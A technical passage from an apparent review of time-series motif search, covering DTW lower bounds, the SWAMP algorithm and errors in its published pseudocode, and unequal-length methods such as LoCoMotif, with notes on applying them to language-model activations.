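The bound can never exceed DTW, because DTW uses the warping path with the smallest total, and every path inside the window has a total at least as large as the bound. Each path visits every position *j* of the candidate at least once, so we can pick one pair (*i*, *j*) for each *j*. The window guarantees that $q_i$ lies between $L_j$ and $U_j$. If $t_j$ is above $U_j$, it is at least as far from $q_i$ as from $U_j$, so the pair adds at least $(t_j - U_j)^2$ to the path's total. Similarly, if $t_j$ is below $L_j$, the pair adds at least $(L_j - t_j)^2$. If $t_j$ is inside the envelope,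 the bound adds nothing. The *n* chosen pairs therefore add up to at least the bound, and the other pairs on the path can't reduce the total because each adds zero or more.

Keogh and Ratanamahatana state the bound for segments of equal length *n*, and suggest rescaling the query when the lengths differ. The bound applies to the total distance along a path, so a search that ranks matches by distance per pair has to divide it by the largest number of pairs a path can contain, 2*n* − 1. This makes the bound considerably weaker.

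The bound takes little computation. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (Lemire, 2008) gives a method that builds both envelopes with at most 3*n* comparisons, whatever the window, whereas finding each maximum and minimum separately would take time proportional to *nr*. The search builds the envelopes once per query, and each candidate then needs at most 2*n* comparisons. For segments of 256 values and a window of 26, DTW fills in about 12,900 cells, while the bound needs at most 512 comparisons. For a nine-token segment with a window of 2, DTW fills in only 39 cells, so the bound saves much less work per pair on short phrases.

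### Tightness and the window

A bound of 1 is not much help when the distance is 17. If the best distance so far were 3, the search would still have to compute DTW for this candidate. The last pair, where a 1 in *q* has to match a 5 in *t*, contributes 16 of the 17. The envelope at that position also contains the neighbouring 4, so LB_Keogh counts only the difference between 4 and 5, even though every warping path must include the last pair.

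Swapping the two segments raises the bound to 4, because the envelope around *t* has a lower edge of 3 at the last position, where *q* is 1. Both versions are valid, so a search can use the larger. In motif discovery, every segment is both a query and a candidate, so both envelopes are available anyway.

Widening the window can only widen the envelope. With *r* = 2, the envelope around *t* reaches down to 1 at the last position and that bound falls from 4 to 0, while the DTW distance stays at 17. With *r* = 0 the envelope shrinks onto the query itself and the bound equals the squared Euclidean distance, which is then also the DTW distance. Lemire proves a general limit on the error. If we take square roots of both quantities, LB_Keogh falls short of DTW by at most

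$$\sqrt{\sum_j \max(U_j - q_j,\; q_j - L_j)^2},$$

which depends only on the query and the window. A researcher can therefore compute a worst case for the looseness before looking at any candidates. In the example this limit is about 5.1, and the actual shortfall is about 3.1.

The shape of the allowed region also affects the bound. Inside the Itakura parallelogram, the last value of *t* can pair only with the last value of *q*, so the bound in the example rises to 20 and the DTW distance to 21. Keogh and Ratanamahatana used the Sakoe-Chiba band in their experiments, and report that the parallelogram would have improved their results by a factor of roughly 4 to 12, depending on the data.

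Tightness here is the bound divided by the true distance, both after taking square roots. In tests on 32 datasets from finance, medicine, engineering and other fields, each using 50 sequences of 256 values and a window of 10% of the length, LB_Keogh's tightness averaged 0.62, while the two earlier bounds averaged 0.20 and 0.14. LB_Keogh ranged from 0.21 on one dataset to 0.87 on another. In a nearest-neighbour search, it removed 57% of the DTW calculations on average, including 87% on ocean measurements, 16% on recordings of brain activity and 13% on data from a robot arm.

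These percentages probably understate what a large search would save. Each query had only 49 candidates, and a larger collection is more likely to produce a close match early, after which a small *b* rules out more of the rest. Keogh and Ratanamahatana confirmed this on artificial data. They also visited candidates in an arbitrary order, and starting with the smallest bounds would lower *b* sooner. Keogh, Palpanas and colleagues tried that ordering for uniform scaling in *Indexing Large Human-Motion Databases*, and the methods that used it ran up to 3.5 times as fast as those that didn't.

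We don't know where language model activations would fall in this range. The envelope is wide wherever the query changes quickly. Successive tokens are often unrelated words, so activations may change more abruptly than ocean temperatures do, which would make the bound loose. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by computing the error limit above on a sample of segments. For activation vectors, each coordinate would have its own envelope and the bound would sum the excursions across coordinates, though having thousands of coordinates brings further difficulties.

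### Bounds that use more information

LB_Keogh uses the window but not several other rules that every warping path follows. Its two predecessors, LB_Yi and LB_Kim, used even less. LB_Yi adds up how far the values of one segment lie above the maximum or below the minimum of the other, which amounts to LB_Keogh with an unlimited window. LB_Kim compares the first value, last value, maximum and minimum of the two segments and returns the largest squared difference.

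In the example, LB_Kim gives 16, a much tighter bound than LB_Keogh's, because it compares the last values directly. But it was the weakest of the three on average in Keogh and Ratanamahatana's tests. We should expect this at a length of 256, where one squared difference is a small part of a sum with at least 256 terms. All three bounds were tighter on short queries. As the length grew, LB_Kim and LB_Yi loosened quickly, while LB_Keogh hardly changed. The shortest queries had 32 values, which is several times the length of a typical phrase. For segments of five or ten tokens, the endpoints could easily account for a large part of the distance.

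Lemire's bound, LB_Improved, adds a second pass. The first pass is LB_Keogh, except that it also moves each candidate value that lies outside the envelope to the nearest edge. This turns *t* = (1, 1, 3, 5) into *h* = (1, 1, 3, 4) and contributes 1 to the bound. The second pass builds an envelope around *h* and measures how far *q* lies outside it. At the last position this envelope runs from 3 to 4 and *q* is 1, which adds 2² = 4, so LB_Improved is 5.

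The two costs can be added because $h_j$ always lies between $t_j$ and any query value that $t_j$ may pair with. For numbers in that order,

$$(t_j - q_i)^2 \ge (t_j - h_j)^2 + (h_j - q_i)^2,$$

since the square of a sum of two non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares. Adding the two versions of LB_Keogh directly would also give 5 here, but it isn't safe in general. If one segment is four zeros and the other is four ones, each version gives 4, which is already the full DTW distance, and their sum would be 8.

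Lemire found that LB_Improved outperforms LB_Keogh on at least some data. Ratanamahatana and Keogh had argued that LB_Keogh could not be improved upon, and Keogh cites eight billion experiments in support in *Welcome to the LB_Keogh homepage!*. Lemire compared the bounds on large collections of artificial series and outlines of shapes, after a tree-shaped index had removed the least promising candidates. Searches with LB_Improved were two to three times as fast as with LB_Keogh on random walks and shapes, but hardly any faster on two simpler artificial collections. Even LB_Improved removed only 40% of the candidates in one of these collections and 15% in the other, so the full DTW calculations still took up most of the time. One of the two was the problem of plateaus and ramps on which DTW had clearly beaten Euclidean distance, so bounds don't necessarily work well on the data that suit DTW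 best.

LB_Improved still does not use order. Lemire proves that it remains a lower bound even if pairs may cross, meaning that a later position in one segment can match an earlier position in the other. In the example, the matching of this kind with the lowest total pairs the last value of *q* with the third value of *t*, and the third value of *q* with the last value of *t*, for a total of 5. LB_Improved reaches that total and cannot exceed it. The remaining 12 come from the rule that the last values must pair with each other.

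Chao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A New Lower Bounding Paradigm and Tighter Lower Bounds for Elastic Similarity Measures*, describe a related weakness in most existing bounds. These bounds divide the DTW table of distances into strips, such as columns, and add up the smallest distance in each. But these smallest distances may all lie in a few rows, so the other rows contribute nothing, even though a warping path has to pass through every row. Chao and colleagues treat the positions in both segments as points in a network and look for the set of pairs with the smallest total distance that includes every point at least once. Solving this exactly would be too slow for a quick test, so they assign a non-negative weight to each point. For DTW, the weights are valid if the two weights in any allowed pair never add up to more than the pair's distance, and the sum of all the weights is then a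 lower bound. Giving the last value of *t* a weight of 1, the last value of *q* a weight of 4 and everything else zero satisfies this condition and again yields 5.

Their bound, BGLB, is the tightest known for six other distances that allow stretching, though some specialised bounds are slightly tighter for DTW. Across all seven distances, it made nearest-neighbour searches on 128 datasets between 24.6% and 84.9% faster than the best existing methods. This improvement is worthwhile, but far smaller than the speedup from pruning at all.

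Another family of bounds uses the corners of the table. A path must cross any set of cells that separates the start from the end, so its total includes at least the smallest value in that set. Near the corners these sets can be very small: the first and last cells each form a set on their own, and the next set at each end is an L of three cells. In the example, the smallest values in these four sets are 0, 0, 1 and 16, which add up to 17, the exact DTW distance. In a longer table the sets grow towards the middle, so it makes sense to use them at the ends and simple columns in between. *Elastic bands across the path* (2018) develops bounds of this type, called LB_Enhanced, which take time proportional to the segment length and are tighter than LB_Keogh in practice.

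| Method | What it uses | Result for *q* and *t*, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LB_Yi | overall maximum and minimum | 1 |
| LB_Keogh, envelope around *q* | query values inside the window | 1 |
| LB_Keogh, envelope around *t* | candidate values inside the window | 4 |
| LB_Improved | both segments, in two passes | 5 |
| LB_Kim | endpoints and extremes | 16 |
| L-shaped sets at both corners | order and endpoints | 17 |
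| DTW | the full table | 17 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | the diagonal only | 21 |

The example favors the bounds that use the endpoints, because nearly all of the warping distance comes from one end. A short phrase whose last token differs could give a similar result, but a segment that differs only in the middle would not.

### Cascades and early abandoning

A search can apply several bounds in turn, starting with the fastest to compute. Each bound rules out some candidates, so the slower bounds run only on the few that remain. LB_Improved already works this way, since its second pass is needed only if LB_Keogh has not ruled out the candidate.

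An even faster test can run first. Keogh and Ratanamahatana divide the segment into frames and replace the candidate values in each frame with their average. They take the maximum of the upper envelope and the minimum of the lower envelope over the same frame, then sum the squared excursions, each multiplied by the number of original values in its frame. The result never exceeds LB_Keogh and takes only one or two comparisons per frame, but it is a looser bound. With frames of two values, the candidate in the example becomes (1, 4) and the envelope runs from 1 to 4 in both frames, so the bound drops to 0. For motif search under DTW, Alaee, Kamgar and Keogh (2020), in *Matrix Profile XXII*, use a hierarchy of bounds that includes downsampled versions, and report that this hierarchy removes up to 99.99% of the DTW calculations.

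Early abandoning saves work inside a single calculation. A sum of squares can only grow, so the search can stop adding as soon as the running total reaches *b*. The same idea applies to the DTW table. Every path crosses every row, so the smallest running total in a row is a lower bound on the final distance. Adding the LB_Keogh terms for the remaining rows makes this bound stronger. Suppose *b* is 4.5, so that neither version of LB_Keogh rules out *t*. After the third row of the table, the smallest running total is 1. The envelope around *t* gives an LB_Keogh term of 4 for the last row, so the final distance is at least 5 and the search can stop without filling in that row.

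The best-known program to combine cascades with early abandoning is the UCR (University of California, Riverside) Suite. Rakthanmanon, Campana, Mueen and colleagues introduced it in *Searching and Mining Trillions of Time Series Subsequences under Dynamic Time Warping* (2012). They believed that thousands of research projects would have used DTW if it had been fast enough, and cited work on gesture recognition that had found it still too slow. The suite compares one query with every position in a long recording. A motif search can use the same tests, but it has many more pairs to check because it compares every segment with every other.

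The time saved by early abandoning depends on which candidates other tests have already removed. Lemire found that stopping the calculation of a bound early changed the total time by less than about 1%. He suggests that the index had already removed the candidates that would have been abandoned quickly. Keogh, Palpanas and colleagues likewise saw minimal benefit from stopping Euclidean sums early. Neither result covers abandoning the DTW table itself, where stopping early can save more time because each row takes much more computation.

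### Envelopes for uniform scaling

As Keogh notes, the lower bound for uniform scaling is still the sum of squared excursions, and only the definition of the envelope changes. The envelope must contain every value that a query position could be compared with at any permitted scaling factor.

As before, the search rescales the first *p* values of a longer candidate *t* to the query's length *n*, with *p* between *n*/*l* and *ln* for a largest permitted factor *l*. Position *i* of the query then meets the candidate value at position ⌈*ip*/*n*⌉. The ratio *p*/*n* lies between 1/*l* and *l*, so this position always lies between ⌈*i*/*l*⌉ and ⌈*il*⌉. Fu and colleagues therefore use the envelope

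$$U_i = \max_{\lceil i/l \rceil \,\le\, k \,\le\, \lceil il \rceil} t_k, \qquad L_i = \min_{\lceil i/l \rceil \,\le\, k \,\le\, \lceil il \rceil} t_k,$$

and sum the squared excursions of the query outside it. The proof follows the earlier one, and is simpler because each query position now has exactly one partner at any given scale.

This envelope covers more positions towards the end of the segment, whereas the one for DTW always covers about 2*r* + 1. With *l* = 2, the envelope at position 20 of the query covers candidate positions 10 to 40, which is 31 values. With *l* = 1.25, it covers only 10 values, from positions 16 to 25. The bound is therefore better at detecting differences near the start. For the earlier toy segment 0, 2, 5, 1 and its eight-token counterpart 0, 0, 2, 2, 5, 5, 1, 1, with *l* = 2, the four envelope ranges are 0 to 0, 0 to 2, 0 to 5 and 0 to 5. Raising the second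 query value from 2 to 4 makes both the scaled distance and the bound 4. If we instead lower the third value from 5 to 3, the scaled distance is also 4, but the bound is 0.

Despite this, pruning can be very effective when the range of speeds is narrow. Keogh, Palpanas and colleagues searched motion-capture data and a mixture of other recordings, with maximum scaling factors from 1.05 to 1.20 and 10,000 candidates per query. Their bound reduced the number of distance calculations by a factor of 100 to 1,000 compared with a brute-force search. A tempo ratio of 1.8, like that between five tokens and nine, is well outside the range they tested.

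Combining scaling with DTW extends the range of positions once more. If warping can shift a match by up to *r*′ positions in the original candidate, Fu and colleagues take the extremes over

$$\max(1, \lceil i/l \rceil - r') \;\le\; k \;\le\; \min(\lceil il \rceil + r',\, m),$$

where *m* is the candidate's length. It is important that *r*′ counts positions before rescaling. A band of *r* positions on the rescaled segment can correspond to as many as *rl* positions in the original, so someone who sets the band after rescaling has to use *r*′ = ⌈*rl*⌉. Using *r* itself would make the envelope too narrow, and the search could then lose true matches.

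Fu and colleagues tested the combined bound on 41 datasets, with a maximum factor of 1.5 and a window of 10% of the query length. It removed 97% of the full calculations on average for sequences of 1,024 values and 80% for sequences of 32. They also tried putting the envelope around the query instead of the candidates. A match at the strongest permitted shrinking may use only the first *n*/*l* candidate values, so the sum has to stop there. This weakened the bound and lowered the averages to 87% and 73%, but the shorter sum took so much less computation that the whole search ran about twice as fast on average.

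Pruning was most effective on smooth sequences and least effective on those that fluctuated sharply. Token segments are short and may also fluctuate sharply. These two conditions gave the weakest results in these tests, so the savings on token segments could be considerably smaller than the test averages.

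## How is the best-matching pair found exactly?

Searching a recording of 20,000 values for matches to one of its own 400-value segments takes at most 19,201 comparisons. A motif search over the same recording takes 184,348,801, one for every pair of non-overlapping segments. The number of pairs grows with the square of the recording's length *n*, and an unrestricted DTW table for segments of length *m* has *m*² cells, so brute force takes O(*n*²*m*²) time. A warping window of 16 cuts each table from 160,000 cells to 12,928, but the search still has to fill in about 2.4 trillion cells.

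Euclidean motif search is much faster because neighbouring pairs share almost all their terms. When both segments move one position to the right, one term drops out of the squared distance and one comes in:

$$d_m(i+1,j+1)^2 = d_m(i,j)^2 - \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 + \lVert x_{i+m} - x_{j+m} \rVert^2.$$

Each distance then takes a fixed amount of work, however long the segments are, so the whole search takes O(*n*²) time. This shortcut doesn't work for DTW, because moving the segments changes the cells where the path must start and end, and the optimal path between them may be entirely different.

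Alaee and colleagues' algorithm, SWAMP (Scalable Warping Aware Matrix Profile), calculates as few DTW distances as possible and finds the motif pair without completing the matrix profile under DTW. It keeps the smallest DTW distance found so far, *b*, and uses lower bounds on the DTW distance to discard segments that can't belong to a closer pair.

### Starting from the Euclidean motif

Pruning works best when *b* is low from the start, so SWAMP first runs the fast Euclidean search to find the Euclidean motif pair. It then sets *b* to that pair's DTW distance. The true motif can't have a larger DTW distance than *b*, because *b* is the distance of an actual pair.

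The Euclidean motif often differs from the DTW motif, but it still gives a useful starting value. In a month of household electricity data, the closest Euclidean pair showed low demand followed by high demand, with a Euclidean distance of 4.08 and a DTW distance of 3.84. The DTW motif was two runs of the same dishwasher program. Their DTW distance was only 2.78, but the Euclidean search missed them because their Euclidean distance was 9.79.

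### From coarse bounds to fine ones

SWAMP next computes lower bounds on a shortened copy of the data. It averages every *D* consecutive values, as the frame-based bound of Keogh and Ratanamahatana does, but it also averages the envelopes, whereas their bound takes the envelopes' extremes. The result is a matrix profile of lower bounds. If a segment's entry exceeds *b*, the segment can't be part of the motif, and SWAMP discards it along with every pair it belongs to. Discarding 98% of the segments leaves 0.04% of the pairs.

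At each level, SWAMP also calculates the DTW distance for the pair with the lowest bound and lowers *b* to that distance if it is smaller. It then repeats the process on the remaining segments with a smaller *D*, until *D* is 1 and the bound is ordinary LB_Keogh.

The following made-up distances between four segments show how this works:

| Pair | Coarse bound | Fine bound | DTW | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
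| A, B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| A, C | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| A, D | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| B, C | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| B, D | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| C, D | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The closest Euclidean pair is A and C, and their DTW distance sets *b* to 6. B and C have the lowest coarse bound, but their DTW distance is 7, so *b* stays at 6. Segment D has no coarse bound below 7, so SWAMP discards it. Among the other three segments, A and B have the lowest fine bound, and their DTW distance lowers *b* to 4. Segment C has no fine bound below 5, so SWAMP discards it too. This leaves A and B as the motif. The search fills in three DTW tables instead of six.

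Using several levels helps because even LB_Keogh takes time. On pairs of random walks, Alaee and colleagues measured 28.6 microseconds for DTW and 1.84 for LB_Keogh. If SWAMP had to compute LB_Keogh for every pair, it could be at most about 15 times as fast as computing DTW for every pair. Coarser bounds remove this limit by making many LB_Keogh calculations unnecessary. Alaee and colleagues also tried tighter bounds, including LB_Improved and LB_Enhanced, but found that the extra time was better spent on LB_Keogh at a finer level.

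### Why the coarse bound grows by √*D*

Each average replaces *D* original values, so the distance between averages understates the distance between the original segments. SWAMP corrects for this by multiplying the distance between averages by √*D*. Alaee and colleagues take the proof for this correction from Zhu and Shasha's *Warping Indexes with Envelope Transforms for Query by Humming*, a paper on finding a song from a hummed tune.

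The reasoning is short. In one block of *D* positions, let $e_j$ be the amount by which the candidate value $t_j$ lies above the upper envelope $U_j$, or zero if it doesn't. LB_Keogh adds up the squares of these amounts. Writing averages over the block with a bar, and supposing that $\bar t$ is above $\bar U$,

$$\sum_j e_j^2 \;\ge\; D\,\bar e^{\,2} \;\ge\; D\,(\bar t - \bar U)^2.$$

The first step holds because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The second holds because each $e_j$ is at least $t_j - U_j$. The same argument works below the lower envelope. Adding up the blocks and taking the square root turns the factor *D* into √*D*.

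No factor larger than √*D* is safe. Suppose that *D* is 2, the upper envelope is (2, 2) and the candidate is (5, 5). LB_Keogh's squared total is 9 + 9 = 18. The averages differ by 3, so the scaled bound's squared total is 2 × 3² = 18, which matches LB_Keogh exactly. Multiplying the distance by *D* instead of √*D* would give 36, which is too high. If the candidate is (2, 8) instead, LB_Keogh's squared total rises to 36 but the scaled bound still gives 18. The scaled bound is weakest when the candidate goes outside the envelope by uneven amounts within a block.

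### Searching the remaining pairs

After SWAMP finishes with LB_Keogh at full resolution, it searches the remaining segments directly. It starts with the segment that has the lowest bound and compares it first with the neighbour that produced that bound. Pairs with low bounds tend to have low DTW distances, so this order is likely to lower *b* early, and SWAMP discards more segments each time *b* falls.

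For each pair, SWAMP first computes a very fast bound from the endpoints, then LB_Keogh, and runs DTW only if neither bound rules the pair out. It uses early abandoning for both LB_Keogh and DTW. It computes LB_Keogh again because the profile kept only each segment's smallest bound, and the segment's bounds to its other neighbours may be high enough to rule those pairs out.

SWAMP applies the endpoint bound late because it rescales each segment to mean zero and unit variance, which would be too slow to do just to compare two endpoints. A researcher who normalized activations once, over a large body of text, could use this bound from the start.

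### Errors in the printed procedure

At each level, the pseudocode for SWAMP takes the smallest lower bound in the profile and, if it is less than *b*, stores it as *b*. In the accompanying text, SWAMP instead calculates the DTW distance for the location with the smallest bound and replaces *b* only if that distance is smaller than *b*. The shorter conference paper by Alaee and colleagues contains the same contradiction.

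Only the version in the text is valid. In the example above, the pseudocode would set *b* to 1 at the coarse level, because that is the bound for B and C. Segment A has no coarse bound below 2, so the search would discard it, even though it is half of the true motif. The search would also skip B and C, because their fine bound of 5 exceeds 1, and would return a distance that no pair has. This would happen on nearly any data, since the smallest lower bound can't exceed the true motif distance. The published electricity test needed tens of thousands of full DTW calculations, so it can't have followed the pseudocode as printed.

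A correct implementation also has to discard segments at every level, even if *b* has not just fallen. The pseudocode in the expanded paper discards them only when *b* changes.

The running text also gives the scaling factor as √*n*/*D*, while the pseudocode uses √*D*. At full resolution *D* is 1, so the first formula would multiply the ordinary LB_Keogh of a 400-value segment by 20, and the result would no longer be a valid lower bound. Alaee and colleagues provide a pair of 64-value series for checking new implementations, with a DTW distance of 2.42, an LB_Keogh of 1.59 and a bound of 0.50 at *D* = 4. Both formulas give a factor of 2 in this test, so it can't detect the wrong one.

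A less obvious problem is where the blocks begin. The pseudocode divides the whole recording into fixed blocks and stretches the resulting profile back to full length, so a segment that starts inside a block gets a bound calculated for a slightly different segment. Suppose the sequence 0, 0, 8, 8, 0, 0 occurs twice among zeros, once starting at a block boundary and once starting one position later. With *D* = 2, the averages are 0, 8, 0 in one place and 0, 4, 4, 0 in the other. Without warping, the scaled bound for the first occurrence is 8, although its distance from the second is 0. A wide warping window can compensate for such a shift but doesn't make the bound valid in general. Averaging from each segment's own starting position would fix this but would require more calculations per level.

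### How much work SWAMP saves

Alaee and colleagues counted how many of the 184 million pairs each bound ruled out in a test on household electricity data, with 20,000 values, segments of 400 and a window of 16. Bounds with *D* = 20 ruled out none. Those with *D* = 5 ruled out 9.76% of the pairs, those with *D* = 2 another 65.71%, and LB_Keogh at full resolution another 24.49%. Only 0.0204% of all pairs, or about 37,600, needed a full DTW calculation. The motif was a complex pattern that recurred at night, which they believe was a washing machine cycle.

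Some details of this breakdown are unreliable. The shares given for the final search add up to more than the 0.038% of pairs that reached it. That search supposedly took less than 0.0001% of the running time, which would be about 0.03 milliseconds for all 37,600 DTW calculations. But most of the time plausibly went to computing lower bounds. LB_Keogh at full resolution alone took 71%.

The timings compare SWAMP with brute force and with SCRIMP, a fast program for the Euclidean search. The last column shows how much longer SWAMP took when it used only LB_Keogh at full resolution before the final search.

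| Data | Brute force | SWAMP | SCRIMP | Extra time with finest bound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 30.1 hours | 29.3 s | 1.2 s | 187% |
| Hip-worn gyroscope | 2.7 hours | 0.27 s | 0.34 s | 1,028% |
| Feeding insect | 23.5 minutes | 0.72 s | 0.05 s | 113% |

SWAMP was about 3,700, 35,900 and 1,960 times as fast as brute force on the three datasets. On the gyroscope data it appears to be faster than SCRIMP, even though SWAMP has to run a Euclidean search first, so its timing probably excludes that search. Including it would bring SWAMP's time to about 0.6 seconds, still 16,000 times as fast as brute force. The coarse levels helped on all three datasets, by a factor of roughly two to eleven.

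Silva and Batista had already published an exact method that computes the complete DTW matrix profile using the pruning tests of the UCR Suite. SWAMP was still roughly 170, 1,860 and 140 times as fast as an optimized version of this method. This is better evidence that avoiding the full profile saves time than the comparison with brute force, which is easy to beat.

Alaee and colleagues also report that a million values of electricity data took eight minutes, which seems inconsistent with the 29 seconds for 20,000 values. If the time grows with the square of the length, a million values should take about 20 hours and 100,000 values about 12 minutes.

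### Where the savings could disappear

These speedups are not guaranteed. On purely random data with a wide window, almost every lower bound is zero, so SWAMP takes O(*n*²*m*²) time. Alaee and colleagues consider this unimportant in practice because such data is unlikely to contain interesting motifs. On the datasets where they found meaningful motifs, the bounds removed at least 99.9% of the DTW calculations before the final search. They argue that the total running time can then approach the O(*n*²) of a Euclidean search if coarse bounds do most of the pruning. In the electricity test, though, computing full-resolution bounds still took most of the time.

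The bound may rule out fewer pairs when the sequences are activations. If activations change abruptly from token to token, averaging them may remove the differences that the bound relies on. Segments can also be short, and averaging a nine-token segment in blocks of four leaves only about two values. This is an inference, which researchers could test by measuring how many pairs each level removes on a sample of real activations.

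All the published tests used one number per position. Alaee and colleagues say the speedup doesn't depend on how DTW handles several dimensions, but they didn't demonstrate this. They also say that extending the search from one motif pair to the best *k* pairs is trivial. That search would prune against the *k*th-best distance, which is higher than the best one, so it would remove fewer candidates.

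Alaee and colleagues joined recordings of two cricket umpires' signals end to end and ran SWAMP on the result. Under Euclidean distance, the best-matching pair was one umpire's signal for "no ball" and his own signal for "six". Under DTW, it was the two umpires' signals for "six", although one of them made it more slowly. SWAMP had to compute DTW for only 0.000308% of the pairs. A researcher could compare different prompts by joining their activation sequences in the same way, provided that the search excludes segments that cross from one prompt into the next.

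SWAMP takes one length as an input and uses it for every segment, so DTW can adjust the timing only within two segments of equal length. SWAMP therefore never pairs a five-token computation with a nine-token one. Even the two umpires' signals had to fit into segments of the same length.

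## How are repetitions of unequal length found and grouped?

To match a five-token occurrence with a nine-token one, a search has to compare windows of different lengths, which SWAMP can't do.

Returning a single pair is a separate limitation, because if a model performs the same lookup in forty places, the motif pair includes only two of them, probably the two most alike in wording and tempo. Guerrini, Germain and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 methods in *Time Series Motif Discovery* and found that about 35% look only for pairs. Pairs have one clear definition and several exact algorithms, while sets are defined in many ways. For example, some methods start from the motif pair and add everything close to either member. Guerrini and colleagues describe the general goal as finding sets that contain every occurrence of each repeated pattern, but each method has to define what counts as an occurrence.

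### Hashing segments of different lengths

Yankov, Keogh and colleagues (2007), in *Detecting Time Series Motifs Under Uniform Scaling*, let repetitions differ in length by a constant factor. Their motif is the segment closest to its nearest non-trivial neighbour, which may be longer. The distance between two segments is the smallest over all permitted stretches of the shorter one. In their opening example, a Euclidean search missed the second of two copies of a wavy pattern because the copies differed in length by 5%.

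Yankov and colleagues reject the simpler approach of finding short motifs and extending the ones that keep matching, because short matches are too common. For example, their paper contains the near-repetition "Hominidae" and "Homininae", but searching its text for similar four-letter pieces would also return thousands of pairs such as "well" and "will".

Comparing every pair at every stretch would take too long, so they turn each segment into a short word and look for words that nearly agree:

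1. Rescale the segment to mean zero and unit variance, divide it into *l* equal frames, and average each frame.
2. Replace each average with a letter, using boundaries that make every letter equally likely under a normal distribution.
3. Pick *k* of the *l* letter positions at random, and add one to the count of every pair of segments whose letters agree at those positions.
4. Repeat with new random positions, then compute the true scaled distance only for pairs with a high enough count.

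Segments of different lengths can match because each segment becomes a word of the same length. With four frames and three letters, the earlier toy segment 0, 2, 5, 1 and its eight-token counterpart 0, 0, 2, 2, 5, 5, 1, 1 both become "abca".

The random positions allow for some disagreement between words. If two words differ in *d* letters, they agree at the chosen positions with probability

$$p = \binom{l-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{l}{k},$$

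and the chance that they never agree in *I* rounds is $(1-p)^I$. For one set of brain recordings, Yankov and colleagues used ten-letter words, five positions and 35 rounds. Two words that differ in three letters then have a 1 in 12 chance of agreeing in each round. The chance of missing them in every round is 4.8%, just under the 5% limit they had set.

The search is therefore approximate. It uses a training set of similar recordings to choose the largest stretch to try and how many scaling factors to skip. On three sets of brain recordings, with windows of 174 values, it found the true best motif in 90%, 100% and 92% of the test recordings, in 2% to 3% of the time brute force took. Trying only every third scaling factor lowered the 92% to 70%. In a martial arts recording, the search paired two performances of the same block, one about 7% longer, whereas a Euclidean search paired two different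 actions. The largest reported stretch was 38%, between two matching double notches in the outlines of 1,231 arrowheads.

Matching five tokens with nine requires a stretch of 80%, twice the largest that Yankov and colleagues allowed. They report that stretches above 20% rarely produced the best motif in the brain recordings. Their distance measure may contribute to this, because it sums the differences at every position of the stretched segment, and a longer segment has more positions. Stretching five tokens to nine adds four terms to the sum, so a search on tokens should probably divide the distance by the segment's length. The words would be harder to adapt, because each letter represents a single number and a five-token segment has too few values to average.

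### Local warping paths

Uniform scaling also can't handle a tempo that changes within an occurrence. *LoCoMotif* (Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues, 2023) allows such changes by comparing pairs of positions and then looking for runs of similar pairs. It accepts vectors, doesn't require occurrences to have a fixed length, and returns sets of matching occurrences. The method adapts an older technique for finding the most repeated passage in a piece of music.

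LoCoMotif normalizes the whole sequence once and then computes a self-similarity matrix, which compares every position with every other:

$$S_{i,j} = \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2).$$

Identical positions have a similarity of 1 and distant ones have a similarity near 0, though typical values depend heavily on the number of dimensions. A repeated passage appears in the similarity matrix as a diagonal stripe, which bends where the tempo changes.

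A local warping path follows such a stripe and, unlike a DTW path, can start and end anywhere. Its steps are (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), where the numbers give the movement in rows and columns. These steps keep the local tempo ratio between ½ and 2. A (1,2) step skips a position, which then has no effect on the match, whereas a DTW path has to visit every position.

A segment of *m* tokens can match at most 2*m* − 1 tokens. For example, four (1,2) steps lead from (1,1) to (5,9), so five tokens can match nine, but the path skips tokens 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the longer occurrence. A match of the maximum length leaves no room for local variation, as with the Itakura parallelogram.

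LoCoMotif chooses among paths by keeping a running total for each cell of the matrix. It first finds the best total among the cells one step back:

$$B_{i,j} = \max\{D_{i-1,j-1},\, D_{i-1,j-2},\, D_{i-2,j-1}\}.$$

If the similarity at the current cell reaches a threshold *τ*, the new total is $D_{i,j} = B_{i,j} + S_{i,j}$. If it doesn't, the new total is

$$D_{i,j} = \max(0,\ B_{i,j}/2 - 2\tau).$$

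A similarity above the threshold *τ* adds to the total, while one below it halves the total and subtracts a fixed penalty. The threshold depends on a strictness setting *ρ*. At the default of 0.8, the top fifth of all similarities are above the threshold.

The table below gives the running totals for the toy pair, with the longer occurrence in rows and the shorter one in columns. It uses the raw values and a threshold of 0.5, and totals outside the table are zero. Only equal values count as similar, because a difference of 1 gives a similarity of 0.37, which is below the threshold.

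| | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | **2** | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | **3** | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In row 7, the last column pairs a 1 with a 1. The best total one step back is 3, so the new total is 4. In row 6, the last column pairs a 5 with a 1. The best total one step back is again 3, but the similarity is almost zero, so the new total is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. Several paths reach a total of 4, and one is in bold. These paths cover six or seven of the longer occurrence's eight tokens, so its boundaries are uncertain by a token or two.

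To extract paths, LoCoMotif starts at the highest total in the matrix and follows the best preceding cells until it reaches a zero or a cell it has already excluded. It keeps the path if at least one of the two segments reaches the minimum length, excludes a cross-shaped region around every cell on the path, and repeats from the highest remaining total. The first path is always the main diagonal, where each token matches itself, so excluding the region around it removes the trivial matches.

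The penalty strongly affects short segments. If the longer occurrence contained 3s instead of 5s, the total of 2 would fall to 2/2 − 1 = 0 and the path would end. A larger total stays above 0 after a mismatch, but the path extends past the mismatch only if later matches raise the total above its earlier peak. After three matches and a mismatch, this takes three more matches. At this threshold, one substituted token in the middle of a five-token phrase would cut the match short, but an extra token there would not, because a (1,2) step can skip it.

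### From paths to sets

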